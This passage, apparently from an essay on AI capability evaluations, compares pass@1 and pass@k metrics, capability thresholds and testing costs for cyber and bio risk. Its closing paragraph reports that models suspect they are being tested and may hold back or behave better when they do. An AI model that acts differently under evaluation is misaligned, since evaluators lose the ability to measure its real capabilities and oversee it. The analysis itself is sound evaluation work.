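On SRE-Bench, by contrast, Astra scores higher with one attempt than GPT-5.6 Sol does with four. When one model is that far ahead, the choice of metric doesn't affect the ranking. The choice matters most when models have similar averages, which is also when a developer is most likely to argue that a new model adds no risk because it scores about the same as one already on the market.

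Comparing one model's pass@1 with another's pass@8 can mislead even if both developers report their results correctly. Suppose one developer publishes a pass@1 of 50% for model A and another publishes a pass@8 of 60% for model B. A regulator might conclude that B needs stricter safeguards, although an attacker with eight attempts would almost certainly do better with A.

### Consequences for capability thresholds

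Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws still unknown to the software's maker, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Neither condition specifies a success rate or a number of attempts, so OpenAI has to judge what "can" means.

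The two conditions probably call for different metrics. An attacker can search a private copy of the software for exploits, so pass@k at a realistic budget fits the first condition, even if the model finds an exploit in only 1% of runs. The second condition includes carrying out the attack on a defended target, so the relevant figure is the chance of success before the defenders respond.

Anthropic also defines its biological thresholds in words. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and one at CB-2 could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because it still had several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1.

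Whether such weaknesses should disqualify a model depends on who would use it. If a model makes serious mistakes in nine answers out of ten, a novice can't rely on it, but a skilled team might discard those nine and use the tenth. Mistakes that appear in every answer are a much better reason to place the model below the threshold, because retrying doesn't remove them. The Mythos 5.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, describes failures of judgement as "subtle yet pervasive". That suggests mistakes that retrying wouldn't remove, though a team could also overlook subtle failures.

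thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision to place Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 but wants to know what score would have changed it. The request is reasonable, since a developer that sets the standard after seeing the results can justify almost any decision. A number alone would cause different problems. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, so a threshold based on that test could not distinguish them. Engadget reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to withstand every model released in 2026, which it did not. A test intended to mark a distant threshold can become too easy within months.

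A threshold could specify a threat, a budget and a probability. For example, a model might cross it if an attacker with $1,000 had at least a 50% chance of taking over a network like AISI's, with no active defence. At the assumed $168 a run, $1,000 pays for five runs, and the April version of Mythos Preview would cross the threshold because its pass@5 is 92%. If the threshold were a 50% chance on a single attempt, the measured 30% would fall short, but ten runs are too few to be confident that the true rate is below 50%. A tester would need about 47 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

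Developers could also use different metrics for different capability thresholds. Google has an alert threshold below its critical level, and Google DeepMind (2025) later added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Pass@k with many attempts suits an early warning, because a model's rare successes show what further training might make reliable. Pass@1 or the chance of success before detection could inform the higher threshold for threats where failed attempts have serious consequences for the attacker. If attackers can retry freely, though, the early warning comes too late, because they can already use a capability that succeeds only rarely.

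### The cost of a full record

Evaluators could publish the result, cost and duration of every trial, and why it ended, so that readers can calculate the metric that fits their own threat model. AISI's results for Zero Energy come close to this level of detail for a single task. They include the number of runs and successes, a run that an infrastructure fault cut short, and the median time and cost.

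Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so they are tied on pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. But the median cost of a success fell by about 61%, from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With $1,000, an attacker could make only two typical runs with the older model but five with the newer one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reads Irregular's tests as showing no improvement between the two models. That may be true of their success rates and still miss the change in what an attack costs.

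At the median prices on Zero Energy, 47 runs would cost about $7,900 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $20,200 with GPT-6 Astra. That is affordable for one task, but a suite of 100 tasks of that length would cost about $790,000 with the cheaper model. A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks, which give a better estimate of the average, and more trials, which are needed to estimate pass@k or pass^k. A sensible compromise is to run every task a few times and spend the rest of the budget on the tasks closest to the threat model.

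A record of thousands of runs is also hard to read, and a detailed one could help attackers by showing which exploits work. A shorter table would mostly solve both problems. If every task has ten trials, the tester can publish how many tasks had no successes, how many had one, and so on up to ten. Readers can use those eleven numbers to calculate pass@k and pass^k for every *k* up to ten, and the numbers don't identify any task.

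The short table leaves out which tasks the model solved. A model that always succeeds on the easiest challenges and fails on the one most like a real attack could have the same eleven numbers as a model that does the opposite. The tester would need to publish separate tables for tasks of different severity, and to say which metric the developer used in its decision and why. Otherwise a company could cite the most reassuring figure and a critic the most alarming one from the same record.

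Even a complete record describes the model only as it behaved in the test. AISI called its Zero Energy results a minimum because the models' behaviour suggested that they could do more. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's newest models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model holds back or behaves better whenever it suspects a test, that affects all the trials, so running ten times as many would narrow the margin of error without correcting the success rate.
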